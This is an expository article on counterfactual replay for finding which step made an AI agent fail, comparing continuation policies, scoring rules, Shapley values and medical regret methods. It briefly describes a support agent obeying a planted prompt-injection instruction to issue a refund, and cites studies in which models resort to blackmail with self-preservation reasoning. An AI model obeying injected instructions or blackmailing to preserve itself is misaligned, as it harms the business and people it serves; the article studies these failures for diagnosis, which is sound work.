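# What the agent does after the changed step: continuation policies in counterfactual replay

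## Replaying a failed run with one step changed

Counterfactual replay is a method for finding which decision made an automated agent fail. An agent here is any program that works on a task through a series of actions, such as a language model that edits code and runs commands, or a robot that fetches objects in a kitchen. After a failed run, an analyst restores the world to its state just before one of the agent's actions, substitutes a different action, and lets the run continue. If the run now succeeds, the original action may have contributed to the failure. The method builds on an old debugging technique, in which engineers record everything a program receives so that they can rerun it exactly. It combines this technique with the usual idea of a causal effect, which is the difference between what happens with an event and what would have happened without it.

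Reading the log takes less work than replaying the run, but it can mislead. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund call is the step that costs money, but the agent made the decision one step earlier, and that decision is what needs fixing. Language models did badly at first when they tried to find such steps from the transcript alone. The best of them named the right step about 14% of the time on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs.

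Replay replaces this guesswork with an experiment, but the experimenter has to choose how the agent acts after the changed step. The agent may still have five or fifty decisions to make. It can keep deciding as it normally would, act optimally, follow a fixed routine such as doing nothing, or repeat the actions in the log. The value of an early decision depends on what the agent does afterwards, so a different assumption about the later steps can change which step is blamed for the failure, even though the recorded run is the same.

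### Trajectories, policies and replays

A trajectory, or run, is the recorded sequence of an agent's states and actions, with its outcome. In this section, s is the state at some step, a is the action the agent took there, and y is the outcome of the whole run, which is 1 for success, 0 for failure, or a grade in between if the task gives partial credit. For an agent built on a language model, the state has two parts: the condition of the world, meaning files, databases and open orders, and the history of messages and results that the model reads before it acts. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. This rule is often random because a language model normally samples its output, so the same agent in the same state may run the tests once and skip them the next time.

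The changed step is the step under examination, and the replacement action, written b, is the action the analyst puts there. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) replays failed runs of agents that work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they refund customers, cancel orders and correct stock levels. The software starts from the initial state and executes every recorded action before the changed step, checking that each result matches the log byte for byte. It then executes the replacement action and shows the agent the result. The same agent, with the same settings, continues until it declares the task complete or runs out of steps. An automatic checker then compares the final refunds, cancellations and stock with what they should have been. Because the agent is random, one continuation proves little, so Canale and Soulis run five.

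Rerunning the whole task from the beginning also resamples every decision before the suspect step, so a success may have nothing to do with that step. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes repairing a failure from avoiding it by resampling. The paper's replay system restarts the agents' software and intercepts each request to a model or tool. Until the run reaches the changed step, the system checks each request against the log and returns the logged answer, ending the replay if a request does not match. At the changed step, it switches to live models and tools. This kind of replay reproduced the recorded failure 81% of the time, compared with 68% for full reruns.

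Outside a simulation, the state can be hard to restore. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents partway through tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs. To restore the state, they re-executed the recorded commands in a fresh container, a sealed copy of the working environment, and compared each output and list of changed files with the recording. Seventy of the 94 runs passed this check. They dropped the other 24, which printed values that differ from one execution to the next.

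Continuations from a restored state can also agree with one another and still differ from the live run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, and compared continuations from the restored snapshots with the live run. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots did not include the position in the stream of random numbers that determines when a tool fails. Once that position was stored too, every copy matched the live run. The final grade did not change in any of these tests, so an analyst who looked only at outcomes would have missed the fault.

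How much this matters depends on the claim. An exact match is necessary only for claims about what would have happened in one particular run, with the same luck. To estimate how often the agent would have succeeded, it is enough that restored runs succeed as often as live ones. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want analysts to state which kind of match they rely on and to measure it by continuing from the restored state with nothing changed and comparing the result with the original.

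### The continuation policy and the value of an action

The continuation policy, written k, is the rule that picks the actions after the changed step. In the back-office replays, k is the agent's own policy. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, call whatever carries out the rest of the run the "executor". It includes the model's weights, the prompt, the format in which the model sees its history, the sampling settings and the treatment of invalid actions. Changing any of these changes k. The remaining budget also matters. Shen and colleagues give a restarted agent only the steps that the original run had left, because an agent with a full budget might recover where the original would have run out of steps.

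Text in the replacement action can also influence the continuation policy. If the replacement is an email or a code comment that contains advice to the agent, the advice would steer every later decision, and a good result would no longer show the effect of the replacement action alone. Canale and Soulis therefore delete or shorten free text in the replacement action, so that whoever proposes it can influence the agent only by changing the state of the world.

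Once k is fixed, each action has a definite action value Q_k(s, a), which is the expected outcome when the agent takes action a in state s and k picks every action after that. If the outcome is either success or failure, the action value is the probability of success. The definition comes from reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the value of an action under a policy π as the expected return from taking that action and following π thereafter, and the optimal value as the same quantity under the best possible policy. The action values for own-policy continuation and optimal continuation are therefore both standard textbook definitions. A reference policy, which is any fixed rule the analyst chooses for the later steps, gives another value in the same way.

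Recorded-action replay fits less neatly because it repeats a fixed list of actions instead of responding to the state, as a policy would. The list still supplies an action at every step, so Q_k is defined, but k now depends on the log of one particular run.

The value of running the tests is therefore defined only once k is specified. The same is true of the two standard scores that compare an action with its alternatives, advantage (against the agent's average choice) and regret (against the best choice).

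### The two-sided and the one-sided score

There are two natural ways to turn action values into blame. The two-sided score compares the replacement with the recorded action, both under the same continuation policy:

Q_k(s, b) − Q_k(s, a)

A positive score means the replacement would have done better, so the recorded action is partly to blame. A negative score means the recorded action was better. Liao and Liang use this quantity and call it net gain. Canale and Soulis also use it, and they call the second term a placebo, as in a drug trial, because the agent's own action goes through the same restoring and restarting as the replacement.

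The one-sided score skips the second set of replays and compares the replacement with what the log shows:

Q_k(s, b) − y

Comparing the changed replay with the original failed run is appealing because the run failed, the analyst changed one step, and now it succeeds. It also needs half as many replays as a comparison that reruns the recorded action too. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a blunt version, in which a step of a failed run counts as responsible if at least one of three proposed replacements turns the failure into a success. The score doesn't involve replaying the recorded action. Shah also measures the change from the observed run, but replaces the step with a fresh sample from the agent's own policy instead of a chosen action.

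Subtracting the two-sided score from the one-sided score leaves

Q_k(s, a) − y

This is the outcome one should expect from state s with the recorded action left in place, less the outcome that the run actually had. A same-action replay measures it directly. The analyst restores the state, puts the recorded action back, and lets k carry on. Nothing about the step has changed, so any improvement must come from somewhere else. Writing π for the agent's own policy, the difference splits further:

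Q_k(s, a) − y = [Q_k(s, a) − Q_π(s, a)] + [Q_π(s, a) − y]

The first bracket is the effect of giving the later steps to a different policy, and it is zero when k is the agent's own policy. The second bracket is luck, since the agent failed this time but might succeed on another attempt from the same position. Faults in restoring the state also affect the measured difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that a comparison between two replays remains valid if both start from the same restored copy. These faults can still distort the one-sided score, because one of its terms comes from the live run.

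In practice the difference can make up most of the score. In one set of failed runs on math problems that Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) replayed in *MASIF*, 49.4% succeeded when a step was repaired and 42.1% succeeded when it was left alone. Liao and Liang prefer the two-sided form for this reason, since a repair should get credit only for the success it adds. At any single step, both scores subtract a constant from Q_k(s, b), so they rank the candidates in the same order. Across steps the choice of score does affect the order, because Q_k(s, a) is different at each step, and finding the step to blame requires comparing across steps.

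On a failed run, the one-sided score also cannot fall below zero, so it cannot show that a replacement would have made matters worse. In one case Canale and Soulis report, one of the models they tested proposed a different refund amount near the end of a run. The agent then succeeded in none of five continuations, compared with three of five with its original refund. The two-sided score is −60 percentage points and the one-sided score is 0.

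*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) removes the difference in another way. It defines the contribution of a set of actions as the observed outcome minus the counterfactual one, which is the one-sided score with its sign reversed. While the replayed run passes through the same states as the recorded run, it reuses the recorded actions and random draws. Where the runs diverge, it samples new ones. A replay with nothing changed therefore returns the logged outcome exactly, and the one-sided and two-sided scores are equal. The comparison is still uneven in one respect, because it compares the single future that followed the recorded action with an average of the futures that might have followed the replacement.

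### A coding agent with three decisions

A small invented case shows how much the continuation policy matters. A coding agent has to fix a fault in a program. At step 1 it either makes a small patch or rewrites the whole function. The patch works with probability 0.6, whatever the agent does afterwards. The rewrite leaves a bug. After a rewrite, the agent runs or skips the tests at step 2, then repairs or submits the code at step 3. A repair always succeeds if the agent has run the tests, because they show where the bug is. Without tests, a repair succeeds with probability 0.2. Submitting the rewrite unrepaired always fails.

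The agent's own policy is poor. It chooses patch or rewrite with equal probability, and after a rewrite it is equally likely to run the tests or skip them. If it runs the tests, it repairs with probability 0.1 and otherwise submits, and it never repairs if it skips them.

The recorded actions are rewrite, skip and submit, and the run failed, so y = 0. The replacement actions are patch at step 1, test at step 2 and repair at step 3. Each replacement is a separate experiment in which the steps before the change stay as recorded and the continuation policy chooses the actions after it. Each cell in the table lists the value of the replacement, the value of the recorded action and the two-sided score, in that order.

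| Continuation policy | Step 1: patch instead of rewrite | Step 2: test instead of skip | Step 3: repair instead of submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own policy | 0.60 − 0.05 = **0.55** | 0.10 − 0 = **0.10** | 0.20 − 0 = **0.20** |
| Optimal | 0.60 − 1 = **−0.40** | 1 − 0.20 = **0.80** | 0.20 − 0 = **0.20** |
| Doing nothing more (skip, submit) | 0.60 − 0 = **0.60** | 0 − 0 = **0** | 0.20 − 0 = **0.20** |
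| Coin-flip choices | 0.60 − 0.30 = **0.30** | 0.50 − 0.10 = **0.40** | 0.20 − 0 = **0.20** |

Under its own policy, the agent tests half the time after a rewrite and makes a repair one time in ten after testing, so the rewrite leads to success with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The patch succeeds with probability 0.60, a difference of 0.55. At step 2, after the rewrite, testing gives a success probability of only 0.10, because this agent usually ignores the test results, and skipping the tests gives 0. Most of the blame therefore goes to the rewrite, since success after it requires both testing and repair, and this agent rarely does both.

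Under optimal continuation, the agent makes no further mistakes. After a rewrite it runs the tests, repairs the bug and succeeds every time, so the rewrite is worth 1, which is 0.40 more than the patch. The mistake is now skipping the tests. That lowers the agent's chance of success by 0.80, from 1 to 0.20, because its best remaining move is an untested repair. An agent that always tests and repairs its rewrites has no reason to avoid them, so step 1 changes from the most blameworthy decision in the run to a good one.

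Doing nothing more means the agent skips any tests it has not yet run and submits. A rewrite then always fails, and step 1 gets the full 0.60. Step 2 drops to zero because the agent submits regardless of the test results. Recorded-action replay gives the same row here because the later actions in the log happen to be skip and submit, but in longer runs the two policies can differ.

If the agent chooses by coin flip, it repairs half the time whether or not it has tested. The probability of success is then 0.5 after testing and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 after skipping the test. After the rewrite, the agent is equally likely to test or skip, so the probability of success is 0.30. Step 2 is again the worst decision, though by a small margin.

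The last column is the same in every row because no decision remains after step 3, so all continuation policies give the same value. This holds for the last decision of any run. More generally, an action value depends on the continuation policy k only through later decisions that can still affect the outcome, which is also why the patch has the value 0.60 in every row. The differences between rows at step 1 come entirely from the rewrite. The scores in a row add up to 0.85 under the agent's own policy and to 0.60 under optimal continuation, so they are not shares of a fixed amount of blame.

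Because y = 0, the one-sided score is the first number in each cell. At step 1 under optimal continuation, it is 0.60. An analyst who ran only that replay would report that a patch raises the chance of success from 0 to 0.6, and would blame the rewrite. But a same-action replay, which leaves the rewrite unchanged, raises the chance from 0 to 1. The step appears to be at fault only because the replay also corrected the later errors (the missing tests and the missing repair), and that correction is counted as an effect of the patch. Of the difference of 1 between the two scores, 0.05 is luck under the agent's own policy and 0.95 comes from replacing that policy with a perfect one.

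The same mistake can make a step with no effect appear responsible for the failure. Suppose the agent names its working branch before step 1, and the analyst replays the run with a different name. The new run succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325 under the agent's own policy, and always succeeds under optimal continuation. These probabilities are also the one-sided scores for the choice of name, but the two-sided score is 0 under both policies. Shah describes this problem in replays under the agent's own policy, where an irrelevant early step appears to have an effect because the replay samples the pivotal later step again.

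### From probabilities to counted replays

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real agent, so analysts have to estimate them by counting successes, and estimates from few replays can easily be wrong. For example, step 2 has a true score of 0.10 under the agent's own policy. With five replays for each action, the standard error is about 0.13, which is larger than the score itself, and all five replays with tests would fail 59% of the time, making it appear that the step didn't cause the failure. A rule that accepts a single success as proof can make the opposite mistake and blame a step wrongly, because three replays of the unchanged rewrite contain at least one success 14% of the time.

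Shen and colleagues handle this by running more replays at some points than at others. They estimate the agent's chance of success at regular intervals along a failed run, using eight continuations at each point. They then narrow down where the largest drops occur, and use 32 continuations on either side of the largest drop. Each failed run took 331 continuations on average. With 32 replays, the chance of missing the effect of the tests altogether would fall to about 3%.

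Running more replays does not settle which continuation policy to use, and the dependence on k also appears outside made-up examples. Liao and Liang took a single failed run in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and tried 18 replacement actions at three steps. When the agent that had failed, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, finished the run, the best replacement was going to the fridge at the first step. When the larger Qwen2.5-14B finished the run, that replacement gained nothing, because the larger model already succeeded from there with the original action. Its best replacement was going to the fridge at step 20. A third and stronger model, Qwen3.8-flash, succeeded from every starting point, so all 18 two-sided scores were 0. On the one-sided score, all 18 replacements would have earned 1, and so would the original actions.

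## The case for letting the agent keep its own policy

A developer who corrects one decision of a failed agent normally leaves its weights and prompt unchanged, so the agent will go on making its usual choices. The argument for own-policy continuation is that a replay meant to show how this agent would have fared with a different action at one step should let the same agent make the later decisions too. In the household run that three models finished in turn, going to the fridge at the first step helped only the small model that had failed. An analyst who let a larger model finish the run would have told the developer that the correction was useless.

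### The policy as a mechanism

Structural causal models make the argument more exact. Such a model describes a system as a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is the rule that sets its value given its causes and some randomness. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, overriding its mechanism, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. In an agent's run, the actions are variables and the policy is their mechanism. Forcing a different action at step 12 overrides the policy at that step only. From step 13 on, the agent responds to a new situation with the same policy, so its later actions may all differ from the log. Copying the later actions from the log, or substituting the best ones available, would mean intervening on every later step as well.

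*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) distinguishes interventions made after agents have settled on their policies from interventions made before. In its example, a worker may go to university, and a firm uses an automated system to decide whom to hire. If someone secretly forces the worker to go, the system applies its existing rule. If everybody knows in advance that a lottery will decide who goes, a degree no longer shows that its holder works hard, and the firm adopts a different hiring rule. Own-policy replay resembles the first case, because the agent responds to the changed situation with the policy it already had.

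The same reasoning appears in research on training. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) study teams of language models that work through a shared written record. To measure one message's value, they return to the point where an agent wrote it, substitute another message and let the team finish the task as it normally would. They hold only the earlier part of the record fixed, because any later changes are part of the message's effect. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) also includes in its definition of a decisive error that the agents resume under their old policies after a correction.

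*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026) proves that if two replays start from the same restored state and share the same continuation policy, scoring and sources of randomness, the average difference between them is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect under that policy. The proof holds for any continuation policy, so it gives no reason to prefer the agent's own. The reason to prefer it here is that we want a forecast for one particular agent.

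### How Causal Agent Replay works

Shah's Causal Agent Replay, an open-source tool from June 2026, turns this position into a procedure. It treats a run as a structural causal model of the form

s_0, (a_1, o_1), (a_2, o_2), …, (a_n, o_n), y

The subscript gives the step, and o_k is the result that a tool returns after action a_k. The user supplies the function that computes the outcome y. The software offers five interventions. For the customer-support agent that obeyed a planted instruction and issued a refund, they might look like this:

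- Resample: let the agent decide again, from the same state and with the same policy.
- Action: force a particular decision, such as refusing the refund.
- Observation: replace a tool result, such as what the order lookup returned.
- Context: edit the history, for instance by deleting the planted instruction.
- Policy: hand the run to a different model from this step onwards.

Only the last of these changes the continuation policy. After any of the other four, the agent itself decides what to do next.

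The software uses resampling for attribution. For each step k, it keeps the earlier actions as recorded, redraws the action at k, and runs the agent forward K times. It reports the share of bad outcomes with a Wilson interval, a confidence interval for proportions that works well for small samples. It also reports a bootstrap interval for the shift from the observed run, drawing repeatedly from the collected results to see how much the shift varies.

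This score is one-sided, so on a failed run (y = 0) the effect at step k is the agent's chance of success from the state just before that step.

### Blaming the latest step that still matters

In the coding example, redrawing the branch name rescues the run as often as redrawing the choice between patch and rewrite, because both reruns give the agent a fresh chance to choose the patch. An irrelevant early step can therefore get the same score as the important step after it.

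Shah proposes blaming the latest step whose confidence interval still excludes zero, and calls that step the point of commitment. Having the agent decide again can rescue the run up to that step, but afterward the agent is committed to failure.

On the coding agent's failed run, redrawing steps 1, 2 and 3 gives success rates of 0.325, 0.05 and 0. The rate for step 3 is 0 because this agent never repairs code it has not tested. With enough reruns, the analyst attributes the failure to step 2, the decision to skip the tests, and not to the branch name.

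The number of reruns can change which step an analyst blames, even when the agent and the failed run are the same. With a 95% bootstrap interval, about four reruns have to succeed before the interval excludes zero. An analyst who makes 20 reruns from step 2 will see at least four successes less than 2% of the time, and will usually blame the rewrite at step 1 instead. With 100 reruns, the chance rises to 74%, and the analyst will usually blame the skipped tests. A step with a very small remaining chance of success therefore counts as the point of commitment if the analyst makes enough reruns to detect that chance.

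The rule also ignores how much each step lowered the agent's chance of success. The rewrite lowered it from 0.325 to 0.05, while skipping the tests lowered it only from 0.05 to 0. In 60 real failed runs of a coding agent, Shen and colleagues located both the largest drop in the chance of success and the point of no return, after which the agent had practically no chance left. The point of no return came a median of 19 steps after the largest drop, and at least 38 steps after it in a quarter of the runs. Where the gap was long, the agent's chances had declined slowly after the largest drop. The point of no return is therefore a poor guide for someone who wants to prevent the most damaging decision.

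Another way to handle the redrawn steps is to use the same random draws in both versions of the run. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) shows that a step with no influence then scores exactly zero on every run. A step with influence can also score zero, if it helps directly and does equal harm through later steps. On a simulated chain of decisions, the paper's method and Shah's rule picked different components. Shah's rule picked the tool call that wrote the final result, where the outcome became inevitable. The paper regards both answers as defensible.

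Shah mentions shared random draws as a possible refinement but notes that they are hard to arrange once the texts the model reads diverge. Divergence also limits Li and colleagues' scheme, which reuses logged actions wherever the replay reaches a state in the log. The scheme suits the small test worlds where they tried it, because a run there can leave its recorded path and return. But once a language model picks a new branch name, the name stays in its message history, so its state never matches the log again.

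Resampling also misses an action's effect when the agent always takes that action in a given state. The redrawn action is the same, so the estimated effect is zero however much the action matters. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* makes this point in general, and step 3 of the coding example illustrates it. A forced repair would succeed 20% of the time there, but the agent never tries one, so the analyst has to force the repair to discover this.

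### Joint failures and Shapley values

Some failures need two mistakes, and no single-step score handles these well. Suppose a run failed because steps i and j both went wrong, and would have succeeded if either had gone right. If the analyst leaves the mistake at one step in place, correcting the other rescues the run, so each step looks fully responsible and the two scores add up to about 2. If the analyst lets the agent redraw the other step, and the agent seldom errs there, the run will probably succeed whatever happens at the step being examined, so both steps look irrelevant.

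Shah's solution is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Let v(S) be the probability of failure when the steps in the set S keep their recorded actions and the agent redraws all the others. The share of step i among n steps is

φ_i = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. In words, the analyst restores the recorded actions one at a time in a random order, notes how much the probability of failure rises when step i's turn comes, and averages over all orders. The shares add up to the total rise in the probability of failure, from all steps redrawn to all steps as recorded. Steps with interchangeable roles get equal shares, and a step that never makes a difference gets nothing.

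In Shah's test case, two steps jointly cause a failure and another step is irrelevant. The total to divide is 0.91, which implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent redraws it. With both redrawn, the run fails with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Restoring one mistake raises this by 0.21, to 0.30, and restoring the other raises it by another 0.70, to 1. Each step comes first in half of the orders, so its share is the average of 0.21 and 0.70, or 0.455. Shah's estimates from sampled runs were 0.44 and 0.45, and about 0 for the irrelevant step. The single-step method overcounts here because redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one, so the two steps score 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to 1.61.

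The same calculation for the coding agent gives a different culprit from the latest-step rule:

| Step | Success rate when redrawn | Fall in the chance of success | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the branch | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrite instead of patch | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.292 |
| Skip the tests | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| Submit without repair | 0 | 0 | 0.017 |

The rewrite now gets nine tenths of the blame. Although redrawing the decision to submit achieves nothing on its own, that decision gets a small share because it matters in the reruns where the agent has run the tests. Some of these reruns redraw an early step but keep a later action from the log, so the Shapley calculation does not use own-policy continuation throughout.

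It also takes a lot of computation, because a run of 20 steps has more than a million sets S. Shah instead samples random orders, pairs each with its reverse to reduce noise, and stops at a fixed budget.

Shah validated both methods only on synthetic models in which the programmer had planted the cause. One was the joint failure, and another had three steps, of which the latest-step rule correctly identified the middle one as decisive. These tests show that the software computes what it should, but not whether the latest step is the useful one to blame in a real agent's run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that Shah recommends reporting how often replayed actions match the recorded ones but reports no figure.

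### Later weaknesses and later strengths

The most common objection to own-policy continuation is that it blames an early step for the agent's later weaknesses. In the coding example, the rewrite gets blame that it would not get under optimal continuation. A defender can accept this and reply that the current agent does better with the patch, so a developer who can change only that decision should make it patch. Whether the blame is fair is a separate question, and moral philosophers disagree about it in the case of people.

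The case for letting the agent keep its own policy is weaker if the developer can change more than one decision. Teaching the agent to test and repair its rewrites would do more good than making it patch instead of rewriting. The analyst will not discover this by replaying one action at a time. They would have to use Shah's policy intervention and replace the model for the rest of the run.

Cutting off the later steps undervalues early ones. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used two methods to measure how much each sentence mattered in a model's written reasoning about mathematics problems. One interrupted the model after the sentence and made it answer at once. The other let it reason to the end, 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it. Sentences that carried out calculations had the largest effect under forced answers, but sentences that made plans or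 expressed doubt mattered more when the model continued by itself. A model forced to answer early has no time to carry out a good plan, and it may lack a calculation that it would reliably have made later.

An agent's later strengths can hide the effect of a step, just as its weaknesses can exaggerate it. Deleting an idea changes nothing if the model would soon have it again. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in a test scenario where models resort to blackmail. They removed a sentence, let the model continue, and removed the idea again whenever it came back. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Planning statements were harder to remove, but removing them had larger effects. Ordinary replay, which allowed the idea to return, had shown little difference between sentence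 types.

### Unfamiliar situations and retrained agents

A replacement action may put the agent in a situation it would never have reached on its own. Its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it would act had it learned to make the better choice. Macar and colleagues found evidence of this when they inserted sentences into models' reasoning to discourage blackmail. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other models had effects close to zero on average. Sentences of similar meaning that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The models continued their reasoning as if nothing had been inserted after about 25% of the insertions the researchers wrote, compared with 11% of the models' own.

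Drawing the replacement from the agent itself therefore makes the continuation more natural. It also limits the analyst to corrections the agent might have made anyway, which rules out the untested repair in the coding example. The evidence concerns sentences in a model's reasoning, which a model can ignore more easily than a cancelled order or a deleted file. The problem may be smaller for such actions, but these experiments do not test that.

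Replays with the old policy can also mislead once the agent is retrained. Suppose the developer trains the coding agent until it always repairs a rewrite after testing, though it still tests only half the time. The rewrite now succeeds with probability 0.5, and the patch's lead over it shrinks from 0.55 to 0.10. If the agent also learns to test every time, the lead becomes −0.40. A list of blamed steps from the old agent would then steer the new one away from the rewrite, which is now its best option. In the terms of Hammond and colleagues, retraining lets the agent choose a new policy in response to the change, and a replay with the old policy does not measure the effect of that choice.

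The natural reply is that a forecast for one version of an agent should be discarded when that version is replaced. During training, Chen and colleagues take a snapshot of the current policy before each round, use it for all continuations in that round, and then discard the scores. On a two-agent mathematics team, this improved accuracy on the MATH500 problem set by 8.28 percentage points over the stronger of the two methods they compared it with. Old scores do no harm there because nobody uses them again, but an incident report that people consult for a year is more likely to mislead them, because the agent may have changed since it was written.

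### The number of reruns

Own-policy continuation is random wherever the agent's policy is random, so the analyst needs many reruns. These reruns provide information that the log does not contain. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes two almost identical sentences in a model's reasoning that raise the possibility of an error. One had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, and the other raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. Measuring this took 50 continuations from every step, in reasoning that can run to hundreds of steps. Testing each step separately also produced many false alarms, so Du and colleagues look for lasting jumps in the whole series of success rates, which combines evidence from neighbouring steps.

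The number of reruns needed depends on the comparison. A few can be enough to compare alternatives at a single decision. When Chen and colleagues ranked alternative messages using four continuations of each, the rank correlation with a 16-continuation reference was 0.69, almost as high as the 0.73 between two such references. A model trained on the same data to predict the values reached only 0.29.

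Ranking steps across runs is harder. Haiyue Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, took 172 steps from 43 runs of a small model in the ALFWorld household simulation. At each step, Zhang compared the recorded action with four alternatives, using 16 continuations per action, and repeated the experiment with new random draws, for 27,520 continuations in all. The sizes of the effects agreed fairly well between the two experiments, with a correlation of 0.74, but the rank correlation was only 0.33. Zhang could distinguish the effect from zero in only 3 of the 172 steps.

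The reruns did better at finding improvements. On 30 failed runs, Zhang used one set of continuations to pick the most successful alternative at a chosen step and the other set to check it. At steps where the model had been least confident, the alternative succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than the recorded action rerun from the same state. Choosing those steps instead of random ones added an estimated 3.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. The experiment supports the forecast that a particular correction would help this agent, but it does not settle whether low confidence is a good way to choose which step to correct.

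## The case for optimal play after the changed step

In the coding example, optimal continuation moves most of the blame from the rewrite to the skipped tests. The argument for this is that a step should be blamed only for the success it put out of reach. If the agent could still have rescued the run, the blame belongs to the later steps that failed to rescue it.

The usual score for this purpose is regret, the value of the best action minus the value of the action taken, assuming optimal play after either one. The rewrite has a regret of 0, skipping the tests has a regret of 0.80, and submitting has a regret of 0.20. These sum to 1, the full drop from certain success to certain failure.

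Regret stays valid when the developer retrains the agent, because it depends on the task and not on the agent's policy. Own-policy continuation favoured the rewrite only after retraining, but optimal continuation favours it from the start. Optimal continuation also suits runs in which several agents or people take turns, because a successor's mistakes don't count against anyone who acted earlier.

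### Regret in medical treatment

A doctor treating a chronic illness also makes a series of decisions, each based on the patient's response so far, and may learn the result only at the end. The statistician Susan Murphy defined a regret function for such sequences in *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2003). Her motivating example was Fast Track, a programme to prevent conduct disorders in children. Each semester a counsellor scored how well a family was functioning, and the score determined whether the family received 16, 8 or 4 home visits the next semester. The team did not think more visits were always better, because it feared that families would come to depend on them.

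Let h be the patient's history up to stage t, meaning all earlier measurements and treatments. The regret of giving treatment a at that stage is

μ_t(h, a) = V_t(h) − Q_t(h, a)

V_t(h) is the expected outcome with the best treatment from stage t onwards. Q_t(h, a) is the expected outcome with treatment a at stage t and the best treatment afterwards. The regret is the difference V_t(h) − Q_t(h, a), which is zero for the best treatment and positive for any worse one. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2012) notes that the regret is also called the advantage. In reinforcement learning, the advantage instead compares an action with the agent's average choice.

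The calculation starts at the last stage. For each possible history, the analyst works out the expected outcome of every treatment and keeps the largest, which is V. One stage earlier, a treatment's value is the average of these V's over the conditions the patient might be in at the last stage, so it already assumes the best later choice. The analyst repeats this back to the first stage.

*Demystifying Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Moodie, Richardson and Stephens, 2007) simulates an HIV trial in which a doctor decides at the start, and again after six months, whether to give the drug AZT. The outcome is the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, after a year. The drug changes the expected final count by 250 − x₁ if given at the start and by 720 − 2x₂ if given at six months, where x₁ and x₂ are the patient's counts at those times. It therefore helps patients whose count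 is below 250 at the start or below 360 at six months. With the best treatment at both times, the expected final count is 400 + 1.6x₁.

For a patient with a count of 200 at the start and 250 at six months, the expected final counts are:

| | AZT at six months | No AZT at six months |
|---|---|---|
| AZT at the start | 720 | 500 |
| No AZT at the start | 670 | 450 |

Suppose this patient never received AZT. At six months the drug would have raised the expected count from 450 to 670, so withholding it then has a regret of 220. The analyst then goes back to the start and assumes the best choice at six months. The expected count is 720 with AZT at the start and 670 without, so withholding it at the start has a regret of 50. The analyst therefore holds the first doctor responsible for 50 of the 270 cells by which the patient's expected count falls short of the best result.

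Statisticians make the same correction when they analyse patients' records. *Variable Selection in Regression-based Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Bian, Moodie and colleagues, 2021) adds the estimated regret of the last stage to the observed outcome before analysing the stage before it. If this patient's final count was 450 and the estimated regret was 220, the first decision would be judged as if the final count had been 670, so the second doctor's mistake would not count against it.

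In this simulation, AZT has the same effect at six months whether or not the patient took it at the start, so the first regret would be 50 under any second-stage rule that depends only on the six-month count. The continuation policy matters when one decision changes what a later one can achieve, as the rewrite does in the coding example.

### Allowing only a few changes

Optimal play may depart from the log at every remaining step, in which case the replay hardly resembles the original run. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) limit the departure by looking for the best sequence of actions that differs from the recorded one in at most k places, where k is a number rather than the continuation policy.

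Their method works backwards like Murphy's, but also keeps track of how many changes are left. Let W(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward from state s over the last r steps, with at most c changes. If a is the recorded action at that point and b is an alternative, the analyst compares

keep a: R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′, r − 1, c)

change to b: R(s, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, b) W(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

R is the immediate reward, P is the probability of moving to the next state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. W is the value of the better option when b is the best available. Once c reaches 0, the only option is to keep the recorded action, so the rest of the run repeats the log.

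Let k be the number of steps the analyst may change. With k = 1, the analyst changes one step and replays the recorded actions after it. When k equals the total number of steps, the agent plays optimally throughout. Intermediate values allow a correction and some follow-up. In the failed coding run of rewrite, skip and submit, the best single change is to replace the rewrite with the patch, which succeeds with probability 0.60. Running the tests doesn't help if the agent still submits, and a repair without tests succeeds with probability 0.20. With two changes, the best plan keeps the rewrite, runs the tests and repairs the code, which always succeeds. Allowing a second change therefore moves the blame from the first step to the last two.

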